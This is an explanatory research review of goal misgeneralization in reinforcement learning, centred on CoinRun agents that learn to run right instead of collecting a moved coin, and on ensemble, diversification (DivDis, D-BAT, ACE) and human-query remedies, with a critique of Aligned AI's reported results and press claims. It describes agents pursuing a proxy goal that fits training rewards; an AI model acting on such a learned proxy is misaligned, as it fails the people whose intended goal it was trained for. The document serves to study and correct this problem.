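The main objection is that the designer must already know which feature to vary. A designer who realizes that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level can move the coin, but any correlation the designer misses will stay in the training levels. Shah and colleagues call anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation a core difficulty, and note that people often fail at it even in image classification. One of their examples is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

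CoinRun supports the objection, since its standard training levels vary a great deal in layout and obstacles without teaching the agent to seek the coin. Varying a goal's position also doesn't determine which of its other features the agent learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, and the agent still followed colour rather than shape when it had to choose. An agent trained on moved coins might similarly ignore a coin of another colour, or chase some other round yellow object.

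However, broad variation may include the relevant feature by luck, as another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows. In a small grid world, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters that chase it. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around and learned to value shields too much. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. The longer episodes included stretches without monsters, so a designer could have fixed the problem by accident, by lengthening the training episodes for an unrelated reason.

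It is hard to say how often this happens outside experiments, because the experimenters knew what the problem was. It is more likely if the training method can use rare cases. A very varied generator might put the coin in the middle of one level in 10,000 without anyone planning it. Those levels would probably have little effect on plain training, but regret-based selection could find them and select them repeatedly for training, even if nobody knows what the proxy is.

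When none of the original training levels separated the goals, the selective methods in the grid worlds failed, except for a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. But the researchers had written those edits themselves, so they had again chosen which features to vary.

Regret-based selection also relies on correct rewards in the unusual levels it finds, an assumption that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states. CoinRun meets this assumption because the game gives a reward whenever the character touches the coin, wherever it is. In a task without such a built-in check, the designer may never have considered what should count as success in unusual cases. A person would then have to decide, and each decision would take effort.

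## Using disagreement among several learned models

A designer has to know that the coin's position matters before deciding to move it. Comparing several models trained on the same levels might reveal an ambiguity that the designer has missed. If the training rewards fit two goals, and some models learn one while the rest learn the other, their outputs will differ on levels where an agent can achieve one goal without the other.

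### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task, usually with the same network design but different random starting weights. Training pushes the models towards the same outputs on familiar pictures but does not determine their outputs on unfamiliar ones, so the models may disagree there.

To use this spread as a detector, a tester runs every member on each new picture and measures how much their outputs differ. This measure might be the standard deviation of the members' value estimates, or the share of members that don't choose the most common action. The detector flags the picture when the measure exceeds a threshold, which the tester can set using only training levels. A single agent's uncertainty about its next action can serve as a similar warning.

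Suppose five critics estimate the remaining reward at 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2 on a familiar picture, and at 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 on a strange one. The standard deviation of their estimates rises from 0.14 to 2.8. A threshold that only 1% of training pictures exceed would probably catch the strange picture. It would also raise two or three false alarms in an ordinary run of 250 steps, so it might be more practical to act only after several alarms in a row.

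### Five agents on CoinRun

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues at Oxford tried this kind of detector in CoinRun, two years before the moved-coin test appeared. They wanted agents to avoid familiar dangers in new levels. They removed every hazard except lava and cut the game to six actions. The agent earned 5 points for reaching the coin and lost 5 for falling into lava or running out of time. Ten million time steps were enough to train an agent in this simpler game. They trained five PPO agents on 10 levels, five on 25, five on 50 and five on 200.

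The five agents first chose actions jointly, either by majority vote or by averaging their action preferences. Neither rule reduced deaths significantly compared with a single agent, though both helped slightly with 10 training levels. Similar averaging over nine agents had reduced deaths in a five-by-five grid, where a wrong move leads immediately into lava. In CoinRun, a jump takes about five steps to land, and the character cannot change course in the air. OATML, the Oxford group behind the study, suspects in its summary that combining agents makes successive actions incoherent, which is more dangerous when a jump depends on momentum.

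Kenton and colleagues then used the ensemble only to predict deaths, so that an agent could call for human help. At each step, they calculated

U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the mean of the five value estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are adjustable weights. They let the agents play 1,000 unseen levels once each, and checked how well U predicted a death within the next 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps. For each setting, they compared the share of deaths caught with the share of false alarms.

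Disagreement helped predict deaths only in some conditions. With 10 training levels and a one-step window, adding σ to the mean improved predictions. The benefit shrank with longer windows or more training levels. A warning one step before death is usually too late in CoinRun, because the character is already in mid-air. Ten levels is also far fewer than the usual 100,000.

The deaths in this study were capability failures. The coin was on the right in both training and testing, so an agent that had learned only to go right would have done as well as one that had learned to get the coin. The same is true of *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which describes an ensemble of policies trained on 500 CoinRun levels to perform well on new levels, again with the coin at the end.

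### Agreement on the wrong goal

An ordinary ensemble can miss a wrong goal because every member may learn it. The members fit the same rewards with the same network and algorithm, so they share an inductive bias. If they all learn to go right, they will all run past a moved coin without disagreeing about where to go.

Training agents from different random starting weights may give only a small chance that their goals differ. Suppose 95% of training runs produce an agent that goes right and 5% produce one that seeks the coin. An ensemble of five would then have about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of containing only agents that go right. A 95% chance of including at least one coin-seeker would require 59 agents, or about 1,800 hours of GPU time at the 30 hours per run that Langosco and colleagues needed. Nobody has measured the true share of coin-seekers, but all ten of Shah and colleagues' runs produced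 agents that mostly ignored the coin.

The networks in an ensemble can all rely on the same feature. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) built images from four blocks, containing a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object such as a vehicle. In training, each block alone was enough to give the right label. They trained 32 networks from different random starts and repeated this five times. Every network relied on the digit. When only one of the other blocks carried information about the label, even the best of the 32 networks was right about half the time, which is chance level for two classes.

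Ensemble members with the same goal can still disagree on levels where the coin has been moved. Their value estimates might differ because a coin in the middle of a level looks unfamiliar, or because some members judge jumps better than others. This disagreement could prompt a person to look at the level, but it would not show that the training rewards fit two goals, and a new kind of monster could cause it just as easily.

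Similar doubts apply to an ensemble of reward models, which are networks that predict reward instead of choosing actions. In *$100/$50 rewards for good references*, Stuart_Armstrong (2021) asked forum readers for published work on a problem he illustrated with CoinRun. A commenter, Oliver Daniels, pointed to an existing method that uses several reward models, but he wasn't sure the models would be diverse enough to include both "go right" and "go to coin". He wrote that rewarding them for making different predictions probably wouldn't help, because a model that rewards reaching the coin and one that rewards reaching the wall predict the same reward on the training levels. He thought measuring differences inside the networks might work.

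### Forcing the models apart

The objection about identical predictions applies only to the training levels. On moved-coin levels, a coin model and a wall model predict different rewards, and a training method can search for such differences without information about which prediction is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces such a method, DivDis, for classifying images and text.

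In CoinRun, DivDis could train a reward model that looks at a picture and outputs 1 if the agent has just earned the reward and 0 otherwise. The labelled data would be pictures from training levels, with their rewards. The unlabelled data would be pictures from moved-coin levels, with no rewards. The network has one shared body and several small output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Training minimizes

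L = Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms. L_fit is the usual classification error on the labelled pictures, so every head must explain the training rewards. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' outputs on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one output reveals about the other:

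I(fᵢ; fⱼ) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) · log₂[ p(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) · pⱼ(b)) ]

In this formula, p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures on which head i outputs a and head j outputs b, while pᵢ(a) and pⱼ(b) are the shares for each head separately.

The optional term L_reg keeps each head's share of ones and zeros on the unlabelled pictures close to a share the designer chooses. Without it, a head could avoid the penalty by outputting 0 on every unlabelled picture, because a constant output gives no information about another head's output.

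Suppose that the heads always agree on the unlabelled pictures, and that each outputs 1 half the time. The shares are then:

| | Wall head outputs 1 | Wall head outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin head outputs 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Coin head outputs 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The two empty cells add nothing to the sum, so the mutual information is

½ · log₂(½ / ¼) + ½ · log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit

If the heads are independent, each of the four cells holds 1/4, so every logarithm is log₂(¼ / ¼) = 0 and the penalty is zero. DivDis therefore pushes the heads from the first pattern towards this second one. A coin head and a wall head would produce the second pattern if touching the coin and reaching the wall were unrelated in the unlabelled pictures.

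Two heads that always give opposite answers also have a mutual information of 1 bit. This is deliberate, because a head that inverts the other's answers relies on the same feature. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce one head that relies on the wall and another that inverts its answers, without either learning about the coin.

Once the heads have separated, someone still has to choose one. Lee and colleagues request labels for the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets most of them right. In one of their image tasks, a single label was enough. Labels for randomly chosen examples are less efficient. With N heads, the number that suffices to find the best one with probability at least 1 − δ is

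m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next. For two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points, 36 random labels give 95% confidence.

The clearest test of DivDis used pictures of birds on artificial backgrounds. In training, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. Each method was scored on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks got 34.8% of those pictures right. Using labels to pick the better network raised this to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. Choosing between networks therefore helped little unless training had made them different. However, DivDis also had unlabelled pictures of birds on the other background, which the ordinary ensemble did not, so the comparison doesn't separate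 the effect of the method from that of the extra information.

### Diversity from the training pictures alone

Teney and colleagues train models to differ from one another without using any unlabelled data. Their method uses each model's input gradient, which shows how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A reward model that relies on the coin would have large gradients around the coin, while one that relies on the wall would have them around the wall. The gradients differ even in a training picture where the coin and wall are side by side and both models predict the same reward.

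For models g₁ and g₂ and an input h, their measure of similarity is the dot product

δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

Each gradient is computed for the model's highest-scoring class. The dot product is large when both models respond to the same features in the same way, and zero when they respond to entirely separate ones. Training minimizes the usual classification error plus λ times the sum of δ over all pairs of models and all training examples. Daniels had suggested something similar for reward models, but this method compares the models' sensitivity to their input rather than their internal representations.

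Both methods have been tried on the four-block pictures, with these accuracies for the best model or head on each block:

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| DivDis with 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| One model, trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

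The gradient penalty found all four cues. DivDis found three with far fewer models, but its best head on the object block, the hardest of the four, was barely above chance. That result may not carry over to CoinRun, because a coin is easier to recognize than a vehicle in a tiny photograph. Still, neither method reliably learns a difficult cue as well as a network that has no easier cue available.

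Image size may be a larger obstacle for the gradient penalty. The original images were 16 by 16 pixels, and CoinRun's are 64 by 64. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method with 8 or 16 models on 32-by-32 images, the models again learned almost nothing except the digit, while DivDis still found the house number and the clothing. Teney and colleagues also applied their penalty to features extracted by a large pretrained network instead of raw pixels. For this to work in CoinRun, those features would have to include the coin.

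A similar condition applies to heads that share a network. Trinh and colleagues found signs that a standard PPO agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, new heads trained on top of that agent's frozen network could not use the coin. DivDis trains the shared network together with the heads, so the penalty can in principle push the network to learn features it had not represented.

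### When diversity finds the intended goal

DivDis needs unlabelled pictures in which the goals lead to different predictions, and the mix of pictures affects how well it works. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied the share of unlabelled examples on which the intended and misleading cues predict the same label. It compared DivDis with D-BAT, a related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains models one after another and penalizes each new model for agreeing with the earlier ones on unlabelled data.

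DivDis did best when the cues agreed on half of the unlabelled examples, and D-BAT did best when they never agreed. At other rates of agreement, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. Both methods fell to chance accuracy as the cues came to agree on every example. Pictures from CoinRun's training levels, where the cues always agree, would therefore be useless as unlabelled data.

Ordinary play on moved-coin levels could also be a poor source of pictures. In most of them, the character touches neither the coin nor the wall, so both heads should output 0. If two identical heads output 1 on one picture in 1,000, their mutual information is only 0.011 bits, so making them disagree reduces the loss very little. Selecting only pictures in which the character touches the coin or the wall would avoid this problem, but the two cues would then nearly always be opposed, which suits D-BAT better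 than DivDis. The designer would also need to know the two candidate goals already to select those pictures.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version of D-BAT that needs no separate unlabelled set, so there would be no need to collect pictures with the coin moved. Many different models can still fit the same training data, however, and most of them have no sensible goal.

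For example, a head could output 1 whenever the character touches the wall beside a coin, as the training rewards require, but output 1 at a wall with no coin nearby only when the background is dark. This rule fits every training picture, and it differs from a plain wall head on many moved-coin pictures. The head would therefore satisfy the diversity requirement without matching the intended goal any better.

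Benoit and colleagues prove that models can disagree widely without any of them being useful. For a two-class problem with 1,000 unlabelled examples, there is a set of 1,999 models that all fit the training data, but no two agree on more than half of the unlabelled examples and none labels more than half of them correctly. Success therefore depends on the network and training algorithm favouring sensible features once the penalty has ruled out the easiest one.

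Their experiments support this. Replacing the best network and pretraining method with the second best reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and the best choice differed between datasets. Which network performed best also depended on the unlabelled data. In a test of D-BAT with one set of unlabelled images, a simple fully connected network reached 89% accuracy and a standard image network 57%. With another set, the simple network fell to 55% and the image network rose to 77%.

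Adding heads did not make up for a poor choice of network. On the bird pictures, DivDis with the second-best network scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. But on the four-block pictures, which had four real cues, Lee and colleagues got better results with four heads than with two. Extra heads seem to help when there are more cues than heads, but a designer who doesn't know the possible goals can't count the cues in advance.

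### No published test on moved coins

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested DivDis, D-BAT or the gradient penalty on CoinRun's wrong-goal problem. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work that trained diverse sets of reinforcement learning policies for other purposes. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues knew of no work that had applied diversification methods like these to reinforcement learning.

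Much of this test would take little compute, because it could begin with reward models and train agents only later. A tester would train two heads on labelled pictures from training levels and unlabelled pictures from moved-coin levels, then check each head on pictures that show only a coin being touched or only the wall. Repeating this with many random initializations would show how often one head learns to detect the coin. The baseline would be two reward models trained without the diversity penalty. If the penalty made such heads much more common, the tester could train an agent on the chosen head's predictions and compare it with an agent given the same amount of training at going right.

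The tester could probably choose λ₁ and λ₂ without any rewards from moved-coin levels. On the bird pictures, Lee and colleagues found that settings that gave high accuracy on held-out pictures like the training ones also worked well on the difficult combinations. However, that task had a few training pictures with the unusual backgrounds, whereas CoinRun's training levels have no moved coins.

The closest published result in CoinRun comes from ACE, a proprietary algorithm that also combines diversification with unlabelled data.

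## Aligned AI's ACE algorithm and its CoinRun result

ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, comes from Aligned AI, a company that Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong founded in Oxford. Concept extrapolation means safely extending the concepts a program learned in training to conditions the training did not cover. In CoinRun, the concept is whatever earned the reward, and the new condition is a level where the coin has been moved. In a 2023 experiment, an agent that used ACE got the coin on 71.70% of moved-coin levels after one answer from a person and no game reward on such levels. A standard agent got it on 59.13%.

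### The experiment

Armstrong and colleagues describe a procedure with six steps:

1. The agent trains on ordinary training levels with the true reward. This supplies labelled examples of situations that earned the reward and situations that did not.
2. The agent explores 50 moved-coin levels, moving mainly right, and saves the pictures from the first 50 time steps of each. It gets no reward information.
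3. ACE compares the new pictures with the labelled examples and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at one high-scoring picture for each candidate and picks the coin.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on moved-coin levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.
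6. The researchers test the agent on 50,000 different moved-coin levels.

A second version, prudent ACE, skips the question to the person and maximizes the average of the two candidates.

Each example that ACE analyses consists of the two most recent pictures, with a bar along the top whose shade of grey encodes the agent's action. A single picture of a character in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling, so it may not be clear whether the character is about to touch the coin. Comparing the two pictures shows how the character is moving.

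The exploration in step 2 produces at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 time steps of play. A good player needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a level, so most of the pictures must come from the early part of a level. The character could touch a coin only if the coin was fairly near the start, and would reach the far wall only on the shortest levels.

The further training in step 5 is 40 times longer than the exploration, but only 0.05% of the 200 million steps in the original training. If attempts average 250 steps, it lasts about 400 attempts. An untrained network could not learn to play CoinRun in that time, so the agent must have kept its skills from the training levels and changed mainly how it used them.

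### How ACE can separate two goals

Armstrong and colleagues call ACE proprietary and do not give its formula. Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues published a version for programs that sort images or texts into two classes, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). Like DivDis, this method trains a network with two output heads. Both heads must give the right answers on the labelled data. On the unlabelled data, it finds the examples on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those examples.

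The published version could be applied to CoinRun by letting each head estimate the probability that the character has just earned the reward. If p₁ and p₂ are the two estimates for an unlabelled picture, the probabilities of the two ways to disagree are

p(0,1) = (1 − p₁) · p₂

p(1,0) = p₁ · (1 − p₂)

The method ranks the unlabelled pictures by each probability and takes the top k from each ranking. It then minimizes

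L = (1/k) Σ_{top k for (0,1)} [−log(1 − p₁) − log p₂] + (1/k) Σ_{top k for (1,0)} [−log p₁ − log(1 − p₂)]

multiplied by a weight and added to the usual error on the labelled data.

Suppose a picture shows the character touching a coin in mid-level, and the two heads estimate the probability of reward as 0.3 and 0.6. Then p(0,1) is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. For a picture of bare ground, with estimates of 0.02 and 0.03, it is about 0.03. The method selects the coin picture and trains the first head towards 0 and the second towards 1 on it, but does not do this for the bare ground. After some training the estimates for the coin picture might be 0.1 and 0.9, which raises p(0,1) to 0.81, and the small accidental difference between the heads has grown into two different rules.

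The designer has to choose k by assuming a minimum for the mix rate, which is Daniels and colleagues' term for the share of unlabelled examples on which the two goals give different answers. They prove that the correct pair of goals has the lowest possible loss if this minimum is no higher than the true rate for each kind of disagreement. If the minimum is too high, the heads have to disagree on some examples where both goals give the same answer. Even when the minimum is low enough, training may not find the correct pair, because other pairs can have an equally low loss. Daniels and colleagues point out that the correct pair also has the lowest possible loss in ordinary training, which puts no pressure on the heads to disagree.

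In CoinRun, the mix rate would be at most 2%, because a level ends when the character touches the coin, so 50 levels can supply at most 50 pictures of that moment out of 2,500. In their main experiments, Daniels and colleagues assumed minimum mix rates of 10% and 50%. The CoinRun version must therefore have used a much lower minimum, a selection of pictures, or a different formula. Anyone reproducing the experiment would have to find a setting that works.

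### Four-fold margins and a gain of 12.57 points

Armstrong and colleagues report one score for each of four policies:

| Policy | Coin share | Margin over random policy | Gain over standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward policy | 55.50% | 0 | −3.63 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 0 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 | 6.29 |
| ACE after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 | 12.57 |

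They describe ACE's result as "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". The figure comes from dividing the two margins over the random policy:

16.20 / 3.63 = 4.46

ACE got the coin 1.21 times as often as the standard agent, not four times as often. It failed on 28.30% of levels, compared with 40.87% for the standard agent, a reduction of nearly a third.

Because the standard agent scores so close to chance, the ratio of the two agents' margins over chance depends heavily on the chance score. With the same two agents, the improvement would have been seven-fold if the random policy had scored 57%, and 2.4-fold if it had scored 50%. The gain of 12.57 percentage points doesn't depend on the random policy, and it is far too large to be due to chance in which levels were drawn.

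Whether 71.70% is a high score depends on the ceiling, which Armstrong and colleagues did not measure. The table below shows the share of the gap closed for five assumed ceilings, measured from the random policy's score in the second column and from the standard agent's score in the third. The standard agent's score is a reasonable stand-in for the invisible-coin score if that agent ignores the coin.

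| Assumed ceiling | ACE, from random policy | ACE, from standard agent | Prudent ACE, from random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 83% | 79% | 51% |
| 80% | 66% | 60% | 40% |
| 85% | 55% | 49% | 34% |
| 90% | 47% | 41% | 29% |
| 95% | 41% | 35% | 25% |

ACE would have closed nine tenths of the gap between the random policy and the ceiling only if the ceiling were 73.5%, which seems too low. Well-trained agents solved about 98% of new levels in the original CoinRun, where the coin is at the end, and a coin in mid-level usually has fewer dangers in front of it. Coins on high ledges are harder to reach, so the ceiling could be well below 98%, but 85% or 90% looks more likely than 75%. If the ceiling is 85% or 90%, ACE closed about half the gap.

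The agent still failed on about 14,000 of the 50,000 test levels. Armstrong and colleagues do not break these failures down into deaths, stuck agents and missed coins, so the share caused by the wrong goal is unknown.

### Turning back for the coin

Behaviour on particular levels can help identify an agent's goal. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, both agents pass the coin and reach the right-hand wall. The standard agent keeps jumping against the wall, while the ACE agent goes back left and gets the coin.

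This is better evidence about the agent's goal than one more collected coin, because an agent that only goes right can touch a coin in passing but has no reason to turn back for one. Still, the agent may not have been seeking the coin. The new reward function gives no reward for staying at the wall, so further training makes the actions that kept the agent there less likely. The agent might then wander away and happen to hit the coin.

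In the other example, the coin lies close to some monsters. The standard agent stays on the left and never approaches, but the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the monsters no longer matter once the agent has its reward, because the level ends there. The path fits that explanation well, but an agent that had merely become less cautious during further training would also move towards the monsters and could touch the coin on the way.

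The researchers chose both levels, so the two episodes show that the agent can behave this way but not how often it does. A random selection, like the one Shah and colleagues published for their retrained agents, would be more informative. A tester could also count the levels on which the agent passes the coin and report how often it turns back to get it. Testing the finished agent with an invisible coin would show how much of its score came from wandering or becoming less cautious.

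### A better goal or more practice

ACE trained for 100,000 steps on levels where the coin had been moved, while the standard agent did not train on those levels. Part of the gain could therefore come from the extra training.

The experiment lacked a control in which a copy of the standard agent gets the same practice with "reach the right-hand end" as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues already had that reward function, because it was ACE's other candidate. If this agent rose from 59% to 68%, most of the gain would have come from practice, but if it stayed near 59%, practice alone would have made little difference.

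Prudent ACE provides part of this comparison. If it had the same further training as the full ACE agent, the two agents differed only in their reward, so the 6.28-point difference between them comes from the choice of reward. That is half of the full ACE agent's total gain over the standard agent. The other half could come from the further training itself or from the coin's share in the averaged reward.

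A rough calculation suggests that better survival is unlikely to explain the full gain. An agent that ignores the coin can only touch it if it gets as far as the coin. Let s be the share of levels on which the standard agent does so, and h the share of those levels on which it then touches the coin. Its score is

s · h = 0.5913

With perfect survival, s would be 1 and the score would be h. For h to equal ACE's 0.717, s must be 0.5913 / 0.717 = 0.825. The standard agent would have to die or get stuck before the coin on at least 17.5% of levels, and about 400 further attempts would have to eliminate these failures. Neither seems likely after 200 million steps of training. The calculation assumes that the agent keeps taking the same kind of path, so it doesn't rule out gains from wandering around after reaching the wall.

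ACE probably did shift the agent towards the coin, and the new goal probably accounts for a good part of the 12.57 points. How large a part is unknown, and with only one score per agent, so is how much it varies between training runs. Several steps in ACE could turn out differently each time, including the choice of exploration levels, the separation of the two candidates and the further training. Ten complete runs, reported with their average, would show whether the coin candidate appears reliably or the published run was lucky.

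Another useful comparison would be a second copy of the standard agent, trained for 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels with the true reward. If it also reached about 72%, ACE's learned reward would be as good as the true one, and the short training would be limiting the score. If it reached 85%, the agent trained with ACE would be missing many coins because of the learned reward. An expert trained on moved-coin levels from the start, like the one Trinh and colleagues used, sets a higher upper bound but doesn't distinguish these two cases.

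The experiment also has no public baseline that uses the same information. Two obvious ones would be DivDis heads trained on the same 2,500 pictures and a pair of ordinary reward models. Either could be given the same human answer and the same further training. The ordinary pair would show whether ACE's way of separating the candidates was needed, since any method could use the labelled examples and the human answer.

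### The case for ACE

The main argument for ACE is that it corrected the agent's behaviour without any reward from the test levels. Moving the coin during training requires correct rewards on the new levels. Where no such rewards exist, ACE could still be used, because it needs only unlabelled experience and one answer. 59.13% is also a fair starting point, since the standard agent had no reward on moved-coin levels either.

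ACE also requires less foresight from the designer, who only has to collect experience from the environment where the agent will be used. The method then looks for a feature that separates the possible goals. The CoinRun experiment doesn't fully test this advantage, because the researchers knew in advance that there were two goals and that moving the coin would separate them. They looked for two candidate goals and found the two they expected. A less familiar task might have a third goal that neither candidate represents.

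The third part of the case for ACE is its generality. Armstrong and colleagues describe the algorithm as model-agnostic, meaning it doesn't depend on a particular kind of network, and expect it to solve many of the other test problems for goal misgeneralization. They think it "could scale to a full solution", but they also call success in one test environment "a good start". That second description fits the experiment better than the paper's title, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, does. An agent that misses the coin on more than a quarter of levels has not solved the problem even within CoinRun, unless the highest achievable success rate is much lower than it appears to be.

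### What the company told the public

In a press release, Aligned AI called the result the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark. The benchmark has no pass mark, so this can only mean that ACE scored higher than the standard agent. Gorman, the company's chief executive, called the advance "a seismic shift for countless industries" in the release and connected it with self-driving cars that could handle unfamiliar streets. The CoinRun experiment tested ACE only in a two-dimensional game.

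The announcement also omits that a person chose the coin for the agent that scored 71.70% in the paper. It describes ACE as noticing the change in the levels and working out that it should go for the coin. The version that worked without a person scored 65.42% and pursued both goals together, because it had no way to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues promise in a footnote that the agent will eventually make the choice itself, but leave that to later papers.

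Fortune covered the announcement in September 2023 in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023). Kahn reported the success rates as 59% and 72% and cautioned that the achievement still had to hold up in real-world testing. The 59% is the score of a standard agent with no remedy applied, but he presented it as the best result of any earlier software under these conditions.

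Kahn also reported that ACE needed 50 examples with the coin in different places, and that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many. The company wanted to need none, so that a system would find the right goal the first time it met an unfamiliar situation. The 50 examples cover only the exploration that produced the candidate reward functions. The agent then played 100,000 more steps on moved-coin levels before the test, so it had seen far more of the new conditions than those 50 examples.

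The company had reasons to publicize the result and to keep the details private. According to Kahn, it had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million, and a patent for ACE was pending. This doesn't count against the scores, but it makes independent checks more important, and secrecy about the algorithm made them difficult.

### Later results

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published code for the CoinRun result or an independent replication of it. The closest thing to a follow-up is by Daniels and colleagues, who mention goal misgeneralization as a motivation. Their experiments use images and text, not CoinRun or any other reinforcement learning task.

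Those experiments supply some of what the CoinRun study lacked. Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets, using three random starts for each setting, and varied the mix rate from 10% to 100%. When they assumed a minimum mix rate of 10%, ACE beat the other methods at a true rate of 10%, but its accuracy declined as the true rate rose. When they assumed a minimum of 50%, ACE did best at true rates of 50% and above and poorly below that. ACE therefore works well when the designer assumes a minimum that is fairly close to the true rate and no higher than it.

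The bird pictures show how much the assumption matters. In the version that Daniels and colleagues used for one comparison, a few training pictures break the link between bird and background. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst:

| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| ACE, assuming at least 10% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
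| DivDis | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, assuming at least 50% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

With the better setting, ACE was about as accurate as DivDis and varied less between runs, but with the other setting it hardly improved on ordinary training. ACE had a clearer advantage in learning the second concept, the background, which its other head identified correctly 90.7% of the time, compared with 72.9% for DivDis. In CoinRun, that would correspond to getting clean candidates for both "go right" and the coin, which would make the two easier for a person to tell apart.

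Daniels and colleagues also propose a way to choose the minimum without using labels from the new conditions. They run ACE with a range of values and keep the highest one before the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on photographs. However, they set the cut-off for "noticeably worse" after seeing the true mix rates and test results, so they haven't yet shown that the method works when those are unknown.

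Another test required programs to recognize when measurements showed a good outcome only because someone had tampered with them. Over eight random starts, ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets. On one of them, it came within one percentage point of the best specialized method without using the suspect measurements which that method relied on. This supports the claim that ACE is general, at least for sorting examples into two classes.

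Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a remaining weakness, which is that two heads can also learn to disagree because of an unrelated feature. For instance, a CoinRun candidate might give a high score whenever a round object is near the character. The most striking picture for that candidate could still show a coin, so a person who picked the candidate would believe they had chosen the coin.

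## Asking a person which goal was meant

A person who knows the intended goal can choose between candidate reward functions that fit the training rewards equally well. A program runs all the candidates on unlabelled pictures and finds the pictures on which the candidates' outputs differ most. The person looks at one of these pictures and decides whether the agent should earn the reward there. The program drops every candidate that contradicts the answer, shows the person another picture if more than one candidate is left, and trains the agent on the one that remains.

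ACE needed one such answer to choose the coin. Armstrong and colleagues say a human overseer would make this choice, but they report no trial with people. The 71.70% is therefore best read as the score after a correct answer. How often people would answer correctly depends on what they see.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early example is by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who credit a similar selection rule to work from 2014. They trained agents for simulated robots and Atari games without showing them the true reward. Instead, contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one. A network r learned to predict these choices from the total reward it assigned to each clip:

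P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r over clip 1) + exp(Σ r over clip 2)]

They trained three such networks, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. People took three to five seconds to give each answer, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

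Selecting pairs by disagreement gave worse results than random selection in some of the tasks Christiano and colleagues tested. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared several selection rules using simulated teachers. On a four-legged walking robot, disagreement beat random selection, even though the teacher judged more of the selected pairs to be ties.

The case for asking about disagreements is stronger when the candidates already fit the training rewards. In the 2017 experiments, the networks were still learning the task, so they could learn something from almost any pair. If one candidate rewards reaching the coin and the other rewards reaching the wall, the person only has to say which goal was meant, and their answer about a picture on which both candidates agree can't show that.

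### What an answer is worth

Picking the right one of k equally likely candidates takes log₂ k bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. The program therefore needs at least one answer for two candidates, three for eight, and seven for 100. It reaches this minimum only if each question splits the remaining candidates evenly.

With four candidate goals, "coin", "any round object", "far wall" and "any wall", a good first picture shows the character touching a coin in the middle of a level, because either answer rules out two candidates. If the person approves, a picture of the character touching a round saw separates "coin" from "any round object". A first picture that fits only one candidate would leave three if the person disapproved.

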